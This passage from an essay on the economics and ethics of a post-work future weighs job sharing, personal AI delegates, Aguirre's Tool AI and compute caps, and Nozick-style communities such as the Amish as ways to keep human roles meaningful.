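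A society could also share out the work that would remain after machines took over most of it, which *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* recognizes there would be. If a hundred people divided twenty full-time jobs equally, each would work about eight hours a week, close to the roughly seven and a half that the refugees' job took. Sharing would work less well for jobs that need years of training or constant practice.

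Competition would affect some jobs reserved for people more than others. A law requiring companies to use human bookkeepers would raise the companies' costs, and they would lose business to foreign rivals. Cowen expects protectionism to slow AI down, but he doubts any country could keep more productive technology out for long, since AI can do the work from abroad. Armies face the most pressure of this kind, while courts and town councils face much less because people can't import their verdicts and votes.

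Some roles need no protection, because customers want a human and will pay for one. Cowen expects this to remain true of songs and works of philosophy, but he also expects fewer creators, each more important, which would not help most people.

### An AI representative for each person

Another possibility is to give everyone an AI delegate that negotiates, votes or manages investments on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue faithfully for people's interests and keep up with other machines. A delegate like this might let an unenhanced person sign complicated contracts safely, without a guardian.

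The representative would protect her stake more than it would give her a role. Nobody pays her to have interests, and if the representative earned money by trading, the representative would be doing the work. She would still take a real part in decisions if she could set its aims, understand a short summary of what it proposed, reject the proposal and switch to another representative. Her part would be token if she approved everything because she couldn't follow the explanation.

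A government could probably afford to provide the computing. Equality would be harder, since the architect could buy a better representative than either bookkeeper. Competition would also push people to stop checking each deal. If one representative can close a deal in a second and another waits overnight for its owner's consent, most opportunities will go to the first. A rule that certain agreements take effect only after a day would remove this advantage, but only if everyone in the market followed it.

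### Tools for people and limits on AI

Governments could instead try to influence what companies build. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants developers to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, because such systems could replace people entirely. He would encourage "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would stay under the control of human experts and make them more effective.

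Such a policy would keep many roles real, because somebody would still have to decide what to do with the tools. It might not protect bookkeepers' jobs, because a program that can only keep accounts has almost no generality, so it could qualify as a tool and still do all their work. Companies would also keep looking for ways to remove the work still left to people, as the employer in the insurance example did.

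Aguirre therefore proposes that governments cap the computing power companies use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. He thinks the caps would be enforceable because only a few companies make the specialized chips. Of these proposals, strict limits would do the most to keep ordinary jobs from becoming make-work, because employers would still need people to do them.

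Holding back AI could do great harm, much of it to people who had no say in the decision. A patient might die waiting for a drug that faster AI development would have produced. The bookkeeper in Malawi could lose cheap medical advice, though she might keep her job and her country might keep its chance to grow by exporting goods that people make. Aguirre would answer that AI tools can provide most of the benefits, and that uncontrolled AI threatens everyone's life.

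Rivalry between countries is again the main obstacle, and Aguirre accepts that lasting limits need international agreement. A fixed cap would also weaken over time. If developers learned each year to get the same results from half as much computing power, after five years the same cap would permit the equivalent of 32 times as much computing power as it did at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering it while companies complained about the growing waste of potential.

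### Communities with different technology

Communities within a society don't all have to make the same choice. Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and Danaher's *What is Utopia?* (2016) reconstructs the argument. Nozick defines a utopia as a world whose members could not imagine another they would rather live in. People want such different things that no single world is likely to satisfy everyone, so the best arrangement lets them create, join and leave many communities. Some communities would welcome enhancement and AI, and others could keep work for unenhanced people.

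The roles in such a community could be real. If the architect founded a town that banned AI-designed buildings, her neighbours would need human architects, though they would pay higher prices and perhaps live in worse houses. Each neighbour would be tempted to order plans from outside, so the town would have to enforce the ban.

Nozick's framework has to exclude "imperialist" communities, which force their way of life on others, but it does not obviously exclude a community that just gets richer and buys up the land. A community of unenhanced people could lose its place this way without anyone coercing it.

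The Amish, a Christian group with about 400,000 members in North America, have kept their own economy beside a far more productive one. Each local church decides which new technologies its members may use, and usually considers whether a device would weaken the community. Some churches allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house. Amish people have real roles, because neighbours rely on one another to bring in harvests and rebuild barns.

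Competition has not destroyed this way of life. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years, because families are large and most children join the church as adults. The disadvantages, including schooling that usually ends at about age 14, fall mostly on the members themselves. Limited schooling makes it harder for those who want to leave to find work elsewhere, so they are less free to leave than Nozick's framework requires.

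The Amish also depend on the society around them for defence, hospitals and customers for their furniture. High land prices have already pushed many of them out of farming and into workshops and construction. If AI made their neighbours vastly richer, land could become unaffordable, though demand for handmade furniture might rise. Their shared limits also rest on a shared faith. The bookkeeper in Ohio lives in a state with one of the largest Amish populations, but very few outsiders join.

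A secure stake could help other communities of this kind buy land and survive a bad year, but it could also weaken them. The Amish object to public insurance because they believe that members should look after one another. Congress has exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security since 1965, so they pay no contributions and receive no pension. If every member of a community received $60,000 a year from outside, they could hire machines to rebuild a barn and would no longer need their neighbours' help.
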